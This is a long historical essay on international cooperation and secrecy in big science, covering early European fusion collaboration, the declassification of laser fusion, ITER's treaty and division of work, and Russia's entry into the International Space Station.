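The British delegates offered to support a study group if it excluded Euratom as a partner and confined itself to a survey. The council accepted this on 27 June. The group could review existing research and make non-binding recommendations, but it would do no research. Euratom and the Nuclear Energy Agency could send observers. H. L. Verry, an adviser to the British delegation, admitted privately that others might see this as "sabotage of the French and Italians' interest".

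Hof concludes that Britain was protecting its lead in fusion and its position as America's nuclear partner, which a Mutual Defence Agreement confirmed the following week. This is a clear example of the worry about relative gains, because Britain's partners stood to learn more from Britain than it would from them, and what they learned might have both commercial and military value.

The study group met three times between September 1958 and March 1959. Its second meeting, with 36 delegates, was open to an American official, but the group's report recommended neither a joint laboratory nor a concentration of effort. That spring, CERN's leaders decided to keep CERN out of a field with commercial and strategic significance. In December 1959 the council concluded that CERN no longer had much to contribute. Adams kept the meetings going as an informal network until 1964. He called the group "more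 or less a private club", though about 250 people attended at least one of the ten meetings.

In December 1958, while the study group was still considering a European centre, British officials recommended a separate national laboratory for unclassified fusion research. Britain built it at Culham, near Oxford, between 1960 and 1964, and combined work there from Harwell and Aldermaston, where Britain designed its nuclear weapons. Adams became Culham's director-designate in August 1959. Because the research was unclassified, Culham could recruit foreign scientists and work with other laboratories, but Britain owned the machines.

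Hof mostly blames British opposition for the lack of a joint laboratory. The archives clearly show that Britain weakened the study group, but it is less clear that a stronger group would have led to a laboratory. The six Euratom countries could have built one without Britain. Instead, from 1959, Euratom gave contracts to national laboratories, and the fusion group it set up at Frascati, near Rome, never became the equivalent of CERN.

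Another explanation is the state of the science. CERN's founders wanted to build a particular accelerator that no member would pay for alone. Fusion researchers did not know which machine to build, so it made sense for each country to test a different and fairly cheap one. They were also competing with particle physics for money and staff. Kjell Johnsen, the Norwegian delegate to the study group, reported that Scandinavians feared taking on fusion would harm CERN's main work. He did not object to a separate European laboratory with CERN's plasma physicists as its core, but nobody pursued the idea.

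### A visit to Moscow and a shared machine

The most productive exchange of the following decade was between Britain and the Soviet Union and involved access to one machine for a few months. At a conference in Novosibirsk in August 1968, Soviet scientists presented results from T-3, a tokamak, which is a ring-shaped device in which a current through the plasma helps confine it. They reported a temperature of 10 million degrees and a confinement time of more than 10 milliseconds, about ten times better than any other machine.

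Western physicists found this hard to believe, so Lev Artsimovich, who led the Soviet work, suggested that Culham send a team to Moscow to check. ITER's *Off to Russia with a thermometer* describes how British researchers arrived at the Kurchatov Institute in spring 1969 with five tonnes of equipment. The trip needed clearance at the highest level, according to *Mission to Moscow*, an account by the UK Atomic Energy Authority.

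The team fired a laser into the plasma and measured the light scattered by its electrons. The electrons' motion shifts the wavelength of this light, so the faster electrons in a hotter plasma spread it over a wider range of wavelengths. By early August the researchers had measured about 88 plasma shots. *Measurement of the Electron Temperature by Thomson Scattering in Tokamak T3* (1969) reported temperatures up to 1,000 electronvolts, or nearly 12 million degrees, and densities up to 3 × 10¹³ electrons per cubic centimeter. Multiplying that density by a confinement time of 10 milliseconds gives a Lawson parameter of 3 × 10¹¹ seconds per cubic centimeter, still about 300 times too low for a reactor.

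The British measurements of the Soviet plasma changed the direction of the field. Princeton immediately decided to convert its main machine into a tokamak and matched the Soviet results six months later. Laboratories in France, Germany and Japan also switched to tokamaks. The Soviet scientists gained credibility they could not have established on their own, and the British proved their measuring technique on the best plasma in the world. Neither side had to pay for the other's machine or agree on who would own the next one.

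In 1968 Sebastian Pease, Adams's successor at Culham, wrote that there was "no pressing need" for a central facility like CERN. But in 1970 the British authority concluded that closer collaboration was becoming important because the next experiments would require very large equipment.

European scientists began designing the Joint European Torus (JET), a large tokamak, in 1973. The European Commission approved it in 1977 and chose Culham as the site, and it started operating in 1983. By the mid-1980s it was the largest magnetic fusion experiment in the world, according to ITER. Europeans were now sharing the design and hardware of a fusion machine as well as the results.

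Cost explains much of this change of mind. Magnetic fusion was no more secret in 1959 than in 1977, but by 1977 Europe wanted a much larger machine. Politics also mattered, because Britain joined the European Community in 1973 and so became part of Euratom, which it had once tried to keep at a distance. But the British authority's review came three years earlier, so at least some officials wanted to collaborate before Britain joined.

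### The secret half opens slowly

There was hardly any laser fusion research to withhold at Geneva in 1958, because nobody had yet built a laser. Nuckolls dates the first pellet designs to 1960 and 1961. They originated in a weapons laboratory, and the exception American officials had written in 1958 covered them.

In a secrecy bulletin, the Atomic Energy Commission (1970) separated open fusion research from secret research by technique. Confining a plasma solely with electromagnetic fields was unclassified, while using lasers to implode material to high compression was secret. This rule was simple to apply, but it depended on nobody outside the weapons laboratories thinking of laser implosion.

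Keith Brueckner, a professor in California who had once worked at Los Alamos, already had it. He came back from a Soviet-organized fusion conference in 1968 excited about lasers, but the commission was not interested, according to Scienceline. He got funding from the Defense Department and then from an entrepreneur, Kip Siegel, and their company became KMS Fusion. Inverse reports that Brueckner's patent applications led the commission to declassify some of Nuckolls's early work. But a former head of classification at the Department of Energy told the Federation of American Scientists that the government also treated some of the company's own technology as secret.

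According to the Department of Energy's list, officials released the rest gradually. In 1972 they released the basic idea of imploding a pellet with a laser. In 1979 they acknowledged that some designs first convert the laser's energy into radiation, which then compresses the fuel. The largest release came in December 1993, as part of Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary's openness initiative.

Foreign competition had made much of the secrecy pointless. Physics Today's *Veil of Secrecy is Lifted from Parts of Livermore’s Laser Fusion Program* (1994) reported that researchers abroad were publishing work that often duplicated earlier American results. The United States was withholding discoveries that other countries could make themselves, and American scientists could not claim credit for them.

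The new rules depended more on an experiment's purpose. Researchers could publish most work on small laboratory pellets, but not on pellets that contained bomb material, imitated a particular warhead or were designed to answer a specific question in weapons physics. Officials had learned to separate open work from secret work more finely, although the science had not changed and the same laser could still be used for both on different days.

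### The National Ignition Facility

The National Ignition Facility (NIF) at Livermore aims 192 laser beams at a tiny capsule of fuel. In December 2022 it became the first laboratory facility to achieve ignition, producing more fusion energy than the laser had delivered. The ratio of fusion energy to laser energy is called the target gain.

| NIF shot | Laser energy (megajoules) | Fusion energy (megajoules) | Target gain |
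|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 2.05 | 3.15 | 1.5 |
| February 2025 | 2.05 | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| April 2025 | 2.08 | 8.6 | 4.1 |
| Planned upgrade, from 2032 | 2.6 | more than 30 | more than 11 |

The April 2025 shot is the record, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026). None of these shots came close to producing net electricity, because the lasers draw roughly 300 megajoules from the grid to deliver 2. In February 2026, NIF's director, Gordon Brunton, said in *National Ignition Facility Update* (2026) that damaged optics had temporarily limited the laser to 1.9 megajoules, which is below full power.

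NIF's main purpose is military. Brunton reported that a recent shot had helped certify that the W87-1, a new American warhead, could survive hostile conditions. NIF had also carried out its first experiment with weapons-grade plutonium. In April the NNSA (2026), the agency that maintains American warheads, approved the next stage of the upgrade. It justified the project by the needs of the stockpile, and its administrator spoke of a "decisive scientific advantage over our adversaries".

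Even so, outsiders can use the facility. The 2026 programme includes experiments on planets and stars, one of them led by a researcher at Imperial College London. The United States can grant this access shot by shot and publish the astrophysics without giving anyone a share in the facility or a say in how it operates. The weapons programme also benefits from ignition without any foreign contribution, so the usual financial reason to seek partners is weaker.

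### Fusion as a business

Magnetic fusion has no comparable military purpose, but its commercial value could give governments and companies another reason to withhold research. CERN's leaders already cited commercial significance in 1959, when no one was close to selling fusion power. In 2025 and 2026, several programmes were planning to sell it.

China has been building its own fusion machines while inviting foreigners to cooperate. It established a state company, China Fusion Energy Co, in 2025 and aims for commercial fusion by 2050, according to World Nuclear News' *China sets out fusion progress, collaboration opportunities* (2026). In Hefei, engineers are assembling a tokamak called BEST, which Global Times' *China's 'artificial sun' hits new milestone with research campus delivered for use* (2026) describes as independently developed. Assembly was more than half complete by October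 2026, and the target for first electricity is 2030. Nine Chinese institutions are jointly developing powerful superconducting magnets for another machine in Shanghai, Yicai Global's *Nine Chinese Research Institutions Team Up to Develop ‘Artificial Sun’ HTS Magnets* reported in August.

At a meeting in Vienna in September 2026, China Fusion Energy's parent company called for a new international platform for fusion engineering. In Global Times' *China invites global partners to deepen fusion engineering cooperation toward practical applications* (2026), the company calls cooperation "the only answer". The hosts signed an agreement with the ITER project, and a Chinese institute signed another with Thailand's nuclear technology institute. State media have an interest in presenting China as both self-reliant and generous, but the agreements show that it has not closed its programme to foreign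 partners.

Earlier openness may have helped China reach this position. Alain Bécoulet, ITER's deputy director-general, told Xinhua that China had started from extremely small laboratories with very little know-how and was now a world leader (*La Chine s'impose comme l'un des leaders mondiaux de la fusion*, 2026). A government concerned about relative gains could see the same history as a warning against sharing.

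In the United States, private companies are doing more of the fusion research, and some use methods close to inertial confinement. In August 2026 the NNSA signed a memorandum with one of these companies, Pacific Fusion, as it broke ground on a research and manufacturing campus in Albuquerque (NNSA, 2026). Both need high fusion yields, the company to sell energy and the agency to study warheads. If the partnership succeeds, its results could be sensitive for both military and commercial reasons.

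Companies do publish results that help them attract investors, such as neutron counts, which show how well a machine performs but not how to build it. The same month, Fuse Energy Technologies announced 1.27 × 10¹² neutrons from a single shot, a record for a commercial fusion company, as Proctor reported in *Fuse Touts 'Highest' Neutron Yield by Any Fusion Company* (2026). NIF's best shot produced about two million times as many.

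This record suggests that commercial prospects reduce sharing of know-how and ownership more than sharing of results. The machines closest to producing electricity for sale are mostly national or private, while conferences, papers and cooperation agreements continue. But two years of announcements can't establish a trend, and private investment may be adding to the shared programmes more than replacing them. China's proposed platform would be a better test if it let foreign partners help design and manufacture the machines that follow BEST.

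## How ITER's members divide one machine and its knowledge

Scientists on both sides of the Cold War had exchanged results in magnetic fusion since 1958, but each side built its own machines. ITER began as a plan to build one together. It is a tokamak, and its designers expect it to release 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating. Its seven members have divided the manufacture of its parts and the rights to what they learn.

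### From a summit to a treaty

In October 1985, a month before Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met in Geneva, the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union jointly sponsor a multinational prototype fusion reactor. Gorbachev had also raised the idea in Paris, where French officials favoured it in principle. According to the ITER Organization, Evgeny Velikhov, who led Soviet fusion research and had been Gorbachev's friend since their student years, was decisive in persuading him. In their joint statement at the summit, the two leaders called for the "widest practicable development" of international cooperation on fusion.

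Declassified American records show more caution than opposition. Casey and Nall (1985), in *Proposed US-USSR Prototype Magnetic Fusion Reactor*, relayed Shevardnadze's proposal within the CIA, and the agency's director, William Casey, arranged for a specialist from its weapons-research office to contact the Energy Department. The released pages of this file contain no objection, though the CIA withheld one page. In the White House's summit fact sheet, *Magnetic Fusion Research* (1985), officials promised to follow the rules of COCOM, through which Western allies restricted exports of sensitive technology to the Communist bloc. They added that scientists in many countries already understood fusion devices and that the Soviet Union had built advanced ones itself.

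John McTague, Reagan's acting science adviser, worried about how his own government would manage such cooperation. In May 1986 he warned Congress against a hasty "Geneva bandwagon", according to his testimony in the Reagan Library's *ICCUSA* file. He said that Soviet negotiators had once made separate deals with individual American agencies and acquired key knowledge of advanced manufacturing, robotics and information processing. These are skills for building machines, so he was probably less worried about plasma physics than about the know-how that a joint reactor would require. Three days later he sent the national security adviser a memo on the fusion initiative. Archivists withheld the memo as classified in 2019, so it may contain stronger objections that are not yet public.

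The financial case for cooperation was strong. By 1987 inflation-adjusted American spending on fusion had fallen to about half its level of a decade earlier, while the next machine would cost well over $1 billion and possibly several times that. The American, Soviet, European and Japanese programmes had reached a similar level, so each could expect to learn from the others, and fusion was too far from the market for commercial rivalry to matter much. In terms of Grieco's formula, the gains looked roughly equal and the states' sensitivity to any gap in gains was low.

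The Energy Department's research advisory board, ERAB (1986), endorsed collaboration but recorded a scientific concern that an agreement to build a large tokamak would commit the field to that design too early. Supporters also hoped for political gains. The Los Angeles Times' *A Star Is Waiting to Be Born* argued that the project would benefit from better relations with the Soviet Union and help sustain them.

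The four programmes had worked together on a tokamak design in the INTOR workshop since 1979 and began designing ITER in 1988, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *The ITER Decision and U.S. Fusion R&D*. In June 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union announced that the conceptual design would soon be complete (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library's *Soviet-United States Joint Statement* (1990)). The Fusion Policy Advisory Committee (1990), whose members included a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, recommended that the United States stay in the project. Engineering design began in 1992.

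By then the Soviet Union had dissolved, which removed much of the American political motive for ITER. In 1993 supporters of a Senate bill still wanted to organize the national fusion programme around ITER, but Congress cut fusion spending by about a third in 1996. Two years later it refused to pay for more design work, and the United States left in 1999. A sponsor state that stops valuing a project's political effect should behave roughly this way. However, the design had also become very expensive, and a shrinking fusion budget might have forced the United States out even if the Cold War had continued.

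The remaining partners reduced the planned power from 1,500 to 500 megawatts, which roughly halved the cost. The United States returned in 2003, the same year China and South Korea joined, and India followed in 2005. The Americans were rejoining a cheaper project whose cost more states would share. Staying out would also have left them as the only major fusion power not taking part.

The members then had to agree on a site. Europe offered Cadarache, in southern France, and Japan offered Rokkasho. In June 2005 Japan accepted Cadarache in return for a fifth of the staff posts, the right to nominate the first director-general, some of Europe's manufacturing work and a separate research programme in Japan that Europe would help to fund. Each side wanted its own site but preferred the other's to no reactor, which is the kind of bargaining problem Fearon described.

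### What the members promised

The members signed the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, in Paris on 21 November 2006. Europe, the host, counts as one member and pays five elevenths of the construction cost (about 45 per cent). Each of the other six pays one eleventh (about 9 per cent). Unlike CERN's members, they do not pay in proportion to national income, so India owes as much as the United States. In return for its eleventh, each gets an equal share of the scientific and technological benefits for research.

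ITER's governing council weights votes by contribution only on less important decisions where members fail to reach consensus. It needs unanimity to set the total budget, change the division of costs, appoint the director-general or admit a new member. A member that pays 9 per cent can therefore block a budget increase that all the others support. Shifting a component from one member to another also requires the consent of the members concerned. Europe has a special veto on safety and licensing because French law applies on the site.

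Under the peaceful-use clause, members may use the material, equipment and technology they receive or generate through the project only for peaceful purposes, and may not pass them to anyone else for use in weapons. The clause does not apply to anything a member develops independently. It also leaves national export controls in force, so a government can refuse to hand over technology that its own law restricts. These terms allowed nuclear-armed states to join without opening their weapons programmes, and India to join although it had never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

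Leaving ITER is much harder than it was in 1999. No member could give notice until the Agreement had been in force for ten years, and Europe, as host, can never withdraw. A member that leaves still owes its full contribution to construction, and if it leaves after operation begins, it must also pay its share of dismantling the reactor. It saves only the cost of running the machine. The Agreement has no procedure for expelling a member. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) reported that Russia still has a role despite European sanctions.

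These promises depend on the members' willingness to keep them. The Agreement provides for consultation and mediation in a dispute, but arbitration only if both sides accept it. For 2008, Congress gave ITER about $11 million of the $160 million the American government had planned to spend, and the other members could do little but object.

### One magnet from six members

Members provide about nine tenths of their contributions in kind. Each has a domestic agency that orders its assigned parts, usually from its own companies, and ships them to France. The member receives a fixed credit for each part, whatever it cost. If a part earns a credit of 100 but costs 150 to make, the member pays the other 50, although most of the money stays in its own economy.

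This system protects members from one another's overspending, but ITER's total cost is almost impossible to establish because no single organization pays it. In 2018 an American energy official put the total at $65 billion, about three times the project's own estimate.

Several ITER members make parts of the same system, though each complete system could have gone to the member able to make it most cheaply.

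| Part of the reactor | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Superconductor for the toroidal field coils, which surround the plasma | China, Europe, Japan, Russia, South Korea, United States |
| 19 toroidal field coils, including a spare | Europe (10), Japan (9) |
| Steel cases for these coils | Japan |
| Six large ring-shaped coils | Europe (5, one of them built in China under contract), Russia (1) |
| Central magnet, which drives the current in the plasma | United States, with Japanese superconductor |
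| Nine sectors of the vacuum vessel | Europe (5), South Korea (4) |

A toroidal field coil is a D-shaped magnet. Its superconductor is a brittle compound of niobium and tin that carries current without resistance at a few degrees above absolute zero. Manufacturers draw the two metals into fine strands, twist these into cable and enclose the cable in a steel jacket. Another factory winds the cable into shape and bakes it for weeks to form the compound, after which the cable can hardly bend. The factory then insulates the winding and seals it in a case the height of a five-storey building. A coil may contain strand made on another continent.

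This duplication raises costs. Suppose tooling a factory costs 20 units and each coil then costs 5. Making 18 coils would cost 110 in one factory, 130 in two and 210 in six. Splitting the work also leaves each factory with fewer coils to make, so it has less chance to improve with practice.

Members accept the extra cost because they want to build fusion reactors of their own. A country that receives a finished coil can study it, but its engineers have to make one to learn how many windings the manufacturer ruined first or which welds distorted the case. The members whose industry starts furthest behind have the most to gain, and as ITER's deputy director-general has said of China, a late starter can become a leader. Giving every member some of the difficult work helps limit relative gains, since no member has to fund another's learning while its own companies get only simpler work, such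 as pouring concrete.

### Who may use the knowledge

An annex to the Agreement covers inventions, designs and documented trade secrets. It distinguishes background knowledge, which a member already had or developed outside the project, from generated knowledge, which comes from work on ITER. In both cases the owner keeps its property but must let others use some of it.

| What a member owns | Other members' public fusion research | Other members' commercial fusion |
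|---|---|---|
| Generated knowledge | Free and irrevocable licence | Licence on terms as good as any other customer gets |
| Background knowledge that ITER needs, except secrets | Free and irrevocable licence | Owner must try to offer a licence or the part on reasonable terms |
| Background secrets that ITER needs | Owner must try to sell a licence or the finished part | Owner must try to offer a licence or the part on reasonable terms |

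Suppose a Japanese company invents a better welding method while making coil cases for ITER. The company can patent the method, but a public laboratory in South Korea can use it for fusion research without paying. A Chinese company that wants it for a commercial fusion plant is entitled to a licence but must pay for it. An aircraft manufacturer has no such right, because the annex only encourages owners to reach agreements for uses outside fusion.

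The company's position would be stronger if it had brought a trade secret it already held to the project. The ITER Organization could use the secret free of charge to build, run and repair the reactor, but would have to keep it confidential. Other members might only be able to buy the finished part. Without this protection, companies would probably have kept their best methods out of the machine.

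The ITER Organization owns what its staff invent and licenses it to members on terms similar to those for generated knowledge. Outsiders have weaker access because members must agree unanimously on the rules for licensing to them. Members therefore get something for their money that other states can't obtain from the published results, which eases the free-rider problem that open laboratories face. A state that withdraws keeps its licences but must continue to honour those it granted.

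The annex covers know-how only if someone has documented it. It doesn't cover an experienced welder's sense of when a joint is about to warp, and no licence could transfer that. This gives members another reason to want to make the difficult parts themselves, because the legal right to use a design is worth much less to a country whose factories have never made anything like it.

### Eighteen years late

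When the members signed the agreement, they expected ITER to start operating in 2016, after ten years of construction at a cost of €5 billion, according to CORDIS's *ITER parties sign agreement*. An American diplomatic cable in Scoop's *Cablegate* gave the date as 2015 and put the cost of building, operating and dismantling the machine at about $10 billion.

| Plan | Start of operation | Start with deuterium and tritium |
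|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2016 | |
| 2016 | 2025 | 2035 |
| 2024 | 2034 | 2039 |

The start dates in the 2016 and 2024 plans are not quite comparable, because the machine would be at different stages of completion. Under the 2016 plan, ITER would have produced a brief, weak plasma in 2025 and then shut down for years of further assembly. The 2024 plan skips that step and starts with a more complete machine, so experiments with real fusion fuel slip by only four years. The new plan also adds about €5 billion to the cost, as much as the members expected in 2006 to spend on the entire construction.

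Repairs caused part of this delay. The vacuum vessel is a steel ring with an interior of 1,400 cubic metres, and welders must join its nine sectors very precisely. The edges of the first sectors, which came from South Korea, were too far out of shape for the automatic welding tools. Chlorine left over from manufacturing had also corroded and cracked cooling pipes on the thermal shield, the silver-coated panels that keep heat away from the cold magnets. Engineers lowered the first section of the reactor into place in May 2022 and lifted it out for repair in July 2023.

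Assembly has since gone much faster. Each of the nine modules combines a vessel sector with two toroidal field coils and a thermal shield. Engineers installed the sixth almost six months early (World Nuclear News' *In pictures*, 2026). Europe completed its last vessel sector in the autumn (World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector*, 2026). On 25 and 26 November 2026, engineers spent 24 hours installing the seventh module, which weighed about 1,400 tonnes with its lifting gear. The last two should follow by the second quarter of 2027, and all the large components for the machine's core are now on site (Xinhua's *세계 최대 '인공태양' 건설 '착착'...내년 2분기 토카막 모듈 설치 완료 예정*, 2026).

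### Did dividing the work cause the delay?

Critics have long blamed ITER's problems on the way members divided the reactor. The central organization is responsible for the design, but the domestic agencies control most of the money and answer to their own governments. If the central organization changes the design and a part becomes more expensive, the agency responsible for that part has to cover the increase, which gives it a strong reason to resist. The Agreement provides for an independent review of management every two years, and in 2013 the reviewer, William Madia, urged the council to align the interests of the central organization and the agencies. He also strongly criticized ITER's senior managers, so he did not attribute all the problems to the Agreement.

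ITER's defenders reply that nobody had built such a machine before and that it would have been late under any arrangement. Delays in national projects give this some support. The United States built the National Ignition Facility alone and finished it in 2009, about five years late and far over its original budget. Germany's Wendelstein 7-X, a large magnetic fusion machine, started up in 2015, about nine years late and at roughly twice the planned cost. The corroded pipes on ITER's thermal shield also had little to do with diplomacy, because a national project could have used the same supplier and process.

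Like ITER, the Joint European Torus (JET) had many member governments, but they gave money to one team, which placed the contracts itself. JET was running six years after its approval. It should have been quicker to build than ITER because it was much smaller and needed no superconducting magnets. Still, its record suggests that ITER's trouble comes less from having many members than from letting each of them make its own share of the parts.

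ITER would probably have been years late anyway, and dividing the work probably made it later still. The division probably did the most damage when something went wrong, because a repair or design change could require negotiation between organizations with separate budgets. But how well the members manage the system also matters. Bernard Bigot, who became director-general in 2015, obtained more authority over the domestic agencies and a reserve fund to pay for design changes. The recent progress has come under the same treaty and division of work, though it is easier to be ahead of schedule after managers reset the schedule in 2024.

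Hochwarth (2026) reports in *Der 1400-t-Hub war nur der Anfang* that twelve robots must next weld the nine sectors into a single vessel without distorting the steel ring. Engineers will then learn how closely the European and South Korean factories followed the same drawings.

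## Why the space station took in Russia and kept out China

None of the ITER partners had a working fusion reactor when they began designing their machine, but the Soviet Union had been launching space stations since 1971. By 1993, Russia knew far more than the United States about keeping people alive in orbit for months. That year the American government brought Russia into a station it had planned with its Cold War allies, but it never made China a similar offer.

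### A station for allies

In January 1984 President Reagan told NASA to build a permanently occupied station within a decade and to invite other countries to join. NASA put the cost at $8 billion, excluding launches. Japan, Canada and nine European countries signed up in 1988 and promised hardware worth about another $8 billion.

By 1993 Congress had provided $11.4 billion for the space station, but NASA had not launched any part of it. Most of the money had gone on designing and redesigning the station, according to *Space Stations* (Smith 2005), a briefing for Congress. NASA now expected to spend $90 billion, including 30 years of operation, while congressional auditors estimated $118 billion. The allies were mostly adding their own laboratories, which made the station more useful but did little to reduce the cost to the United States. In June 1993 the House of Representatives voted 216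 to 215 to continue the project.

### What Russia brought

Russia's Mir station had been in orbit since 1986, and Russian engineers were planning a replacement that their government could hardly afford. In March 1993 the heads of the Russian Space Agency and Energia, the company that built Russia's crewed spacecraft, wrote to NASA that combining the two countries' programmes could save "billions of dollars".

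President Clinton had political reasons to favor bringing Russia into the space station. *U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Human Space Flight* (Logsdon and Millar, 2001) describes an administration looking for dramatic ways to support President Boris Yeltsin, who was fighting opponents in the Russian parliament. American officials also feared that unpaid Russian rocket engineers would sell their skills to governments that wanted missiles. The two companies with the most to gain from a joint station, Energia and Khrunichev, also built military spacecraft and missile parts.

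The United States and Russia agreed on the outline of a joint space station in September 1993. In October, the United States formally told its existing partners that it wanted to invite Russia, and together they issued the invitation in December.

NASA said Russia's participation would save it $2 billion by 2002. However, $1.6 billion of this came from finishing assembly 15 months earlier, which meant NASA no longer counted the running costs of those months as assembly costs. GAO's *Space Station* (1994), a report by Congress's auditors, found no net saving.

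| Effect of Russian participation on NASA's spending | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Savings within the station programme | −0.5 |
| Extra work within the station programme | +0.9 |
| Contract with the Russian Space Agency | +0.4 |
| Two more shuttle flights for assembly | +0.75 |
| Changes to the shuttle and extra visits to Mir | +0.24 |
| Net cost | +1.8 |

Some of the extra cost came from geography. Rockets from Russia's launch site at Baikonur, in Kazakhstan, can't efficiently reach an orbit that stays close to the equator. The partners therefore had to tilt the station's orbit to 51.6 degrees instead of roughly 29, which cut the shuttle's payload by about 13,000 pounds (almost six tonnes).

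NASA objected that the auditors had priced each additional shuttle flight at the average cost of $373 million, although one more flight cost only about $40 million in fuel and other expendables. The objection was reasonable, but even at NASA's lower figure, Russian participation would have added about $1.1 billion in costs.

Russia's participation made the station better. The new design had room for six people instead of four, a quarter more usable space and a second way of getting there. It was also easier to defend in Congress, where the project won a similar vote a year later by more than 100. The redesign had also cut the projected cost, so Russia's participation doesn't fully explain the larger majority. Still, the cost motive seems to have worked indirectly, because Russia's participation helped persuade Congress to keep paying even though it didn't make the station cheaper for the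 United States.

### The engines for India

One dispute nearly prevented the deal. In 1991 Glavkosmos, the trading arm of the Soviet space programme, agreed to sell India's space agency two cryogenic rocket engines and the technology to make more. These engines burn liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen, which must be kept extremely cold. They work very well for launching satellites but are awkward for missiles, which must be ready to launch for long periods.

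In 1992 the United States imposed sanctions on the Russian and Indian space organizations, saying that the engine sale violated the Missile Technology Control Regime, under which member countries restrict exports of missile technology. In a statement archived by the Federation of American Scientists, the US government said that all the members considered the deal inconsistent with their guidelines. Russia, which was not yet a member, replied that the engines were specialized space equipment. The Week's *The Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal and MTCR* (2026), an Indian opinion piece, adds that no country has fielded a missile with a cryogenic engine. But the members restricted launcher technology in general, on the grounds that much of it could be used for missiles.

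The Americans were willing to let India have finished engines but objected to the know-how, Smith writes.

In June 1993 the Clinton administration threatened wider sanctions and offered Russia the prospect of "billions" in contracts, the Los Angeles Times (1993) reported. The offer included access to the commercial launch market, which Washington could control because most commercial satellites contained American parts. Russia gave way in July, promising to follow the regime's rules and to sell India engines without the technology. The Christian Science Monitor's *Russians Up in Arms About Cancellation of Rocket Deal* reported objections from Glavkosmos, which stood to lose the business.

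Speaking to the Russian parliament, Yuri Koptev, head of the Russian Space Agency, defended cancelling the Indian contract on commercial grounds. He valued American goodwill at about $600 million and the contract at $350 million, according to India Environment Portal's *Russia's selfish volte face* (1993). He also pointed out that cancelling would remove a potential competitor in satellite launches.

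Russia had claimed that changing the contract would cost it $400 million, and NASA then agreed to pay the Russian Space Agency exactly that amount, which looks like compensation. But NASA also got something in return, since about $335 million paid for work connected with Mir, where American astronauts learned to live on a station for months at a time.

India eventually bought seven finished engines, and FlightGlobal reported that India was speeding up work on its own engine. An Indian cryogenic engine first flew successfully in January 2014, more than 20 years after the original contract. Development would have taken some of that time anyway, but losing the technology transfer very probably delayed India by years. India joined the control regime in 2016, and in December 2025 Russia agreed to transfer the technology for a different, semi-cryogenic engine (Business Today's *Game-changer for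 ISRO*, 2025).

### Did the bargain restrain Russia?

In December 2000, Logsdon and Millar asked a group of specialists whether the station had made Russia more careful about missile exports. Most thought it had, at least within the space industry. The Russian Space Agency had set up an export-control department, trained staff at its factories and turned down a contract with Taiwan. The United States had imposed sanctions on ten Russian organizations for helping Iran, but none was a major station contractor.

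This evidence is encouraging but weak. The companies that won American contracts had the most attractive products, so they already had less need of customers like Iran. NASA also paid for the assessment, and one of the specialists had helped design the policy in 1993. A sceptic in the group argued that the station could provide work for only a small part of Russia's rocket industry, and that the basic technology of ballistic missiles was fifty years old and widely available.

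The United States also found it hard to use the station as leverage. In 2000 Congress barred NASA from making most station payments to Russia unless the president certified that Russia was preventing missile and weapons transfers to Iran. Congress amended the law in 2005 because NASA was about to run out of free seats on Russian spacecraft and needed to buy more.

### Joining modules without sharing their designs

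The partners signed a new treaty in Washington on 29 January 1998. The *Agreement among the Government of Canada, Governments of Member States* (Tractatenblad, 1998) covers all five, counting the European countries as one. In *Registration and Jurisdiction Aspects of the International Space Station*, Zhukov (1999) writes that the negotiators faced a dilemma over whether to treat the station as a single object. They decided that each partner would register, own and control the parts it supplied.

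The station is legally divided among its partners. If an American astronaut invents something in the Japanese laboratory, patent law treats the invention as made in Japan. Each partner also keeps jurisdiction over its own citizens, wherever they are on board. Each partner decides whether a proposed use of its own laboratory is peaceful, so it doesn't have to accept anyone else's definition there. But it can't use this power to stop others from drawing on shared services such as electricity.

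Partners earn rights on the station by contributing to it. A partner that supplies a laboratory keeps the use of it, except for a fixed share that goes to partners supplying power, transport or other services. It may barter or sell any of its share that it doesn't need. Europe built two connecting modules and a windowed dome for NASA, which in return agreed to launch Europe's laboratory and provide other services. Japan agreed to build a centrifuge on similar terms. Like ITER's in-kind contributions, barter let each government spend its money at home.

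The station's rules on sharing knowledge are much tighter than ITER's. Engineers who join two modules need to know the shape of the connecting port, the loads it must bear and the voltage on the other side. The partners normally exchange such information freely. They can mark detailed design and manufacturing data as restricted, and the recipient may use it only for its work on the station. No partner has to transfer anything its own laws forbid. ITER's members get licences to use one another's project inventions for fusion research, but the station's partners get no comparable right.

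The station was fairly separable from missile technology because each partner could build and launch its own rockets, the most sensitive machines in the programme, without showing the others how they worked. Still, one of Logsdon and Millar's specialists warned that Russian engineers might use what they learned from the civilian work to improve their military research.

The United States leads the station's overall management, although the partners aim for consensus. Their commitments are formally much looser than those of ITER's members. Their financial promises depend on what their parliaments approve, and any of them can leave with a year's notice. Only Canada would have to leave its equipment for the Americans to use, because the station needs its robotic arm.

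### Why neither side could leave easily

The station's engineering ties the United States and Russia together much more closely than the treaty does. The station orbits about 400 kilometres up, where traces of air slow it and make it sink. Russian engines and Progress cargo ships were designed to push it back up. American solar arrays supply most of the electricity, including power for the Russian modules, and American gyroscopes hold the station steady without burning fuel.

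Congress had wanted to avoid depending on Russia, and said in 1993 that Russian participation should "enhance and not enable" the station. But the first crews could not have lived aboard without Zvezda, the Russian living quarters, or escaped in an emergency without a Russian Soyuz capsule.

This dependence soon caused delays and added expense. Russia ran short of money, and by 1997 Zvezda was eight months behind schedule (GAO's *Space Station*, 1997). NASA began building a substitute control module in case Zvezda never arrived. Zvezda reached orbit in 2000, more than two years late. A NASA official conceded in 1998 that having Russia as a partner had added $1 billion to the cost.

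The benefits of including Russia became clear after February 2003, when the shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its way home and NASA grounded the fleet. For two and a half years, crews could reach the station only on Russia's Soyuz spacecraft. The partners cut the crew from three to two to save supplies, but they never had to abandon the station. Russia carried the American astronauts without charge under a 1996 agreement.

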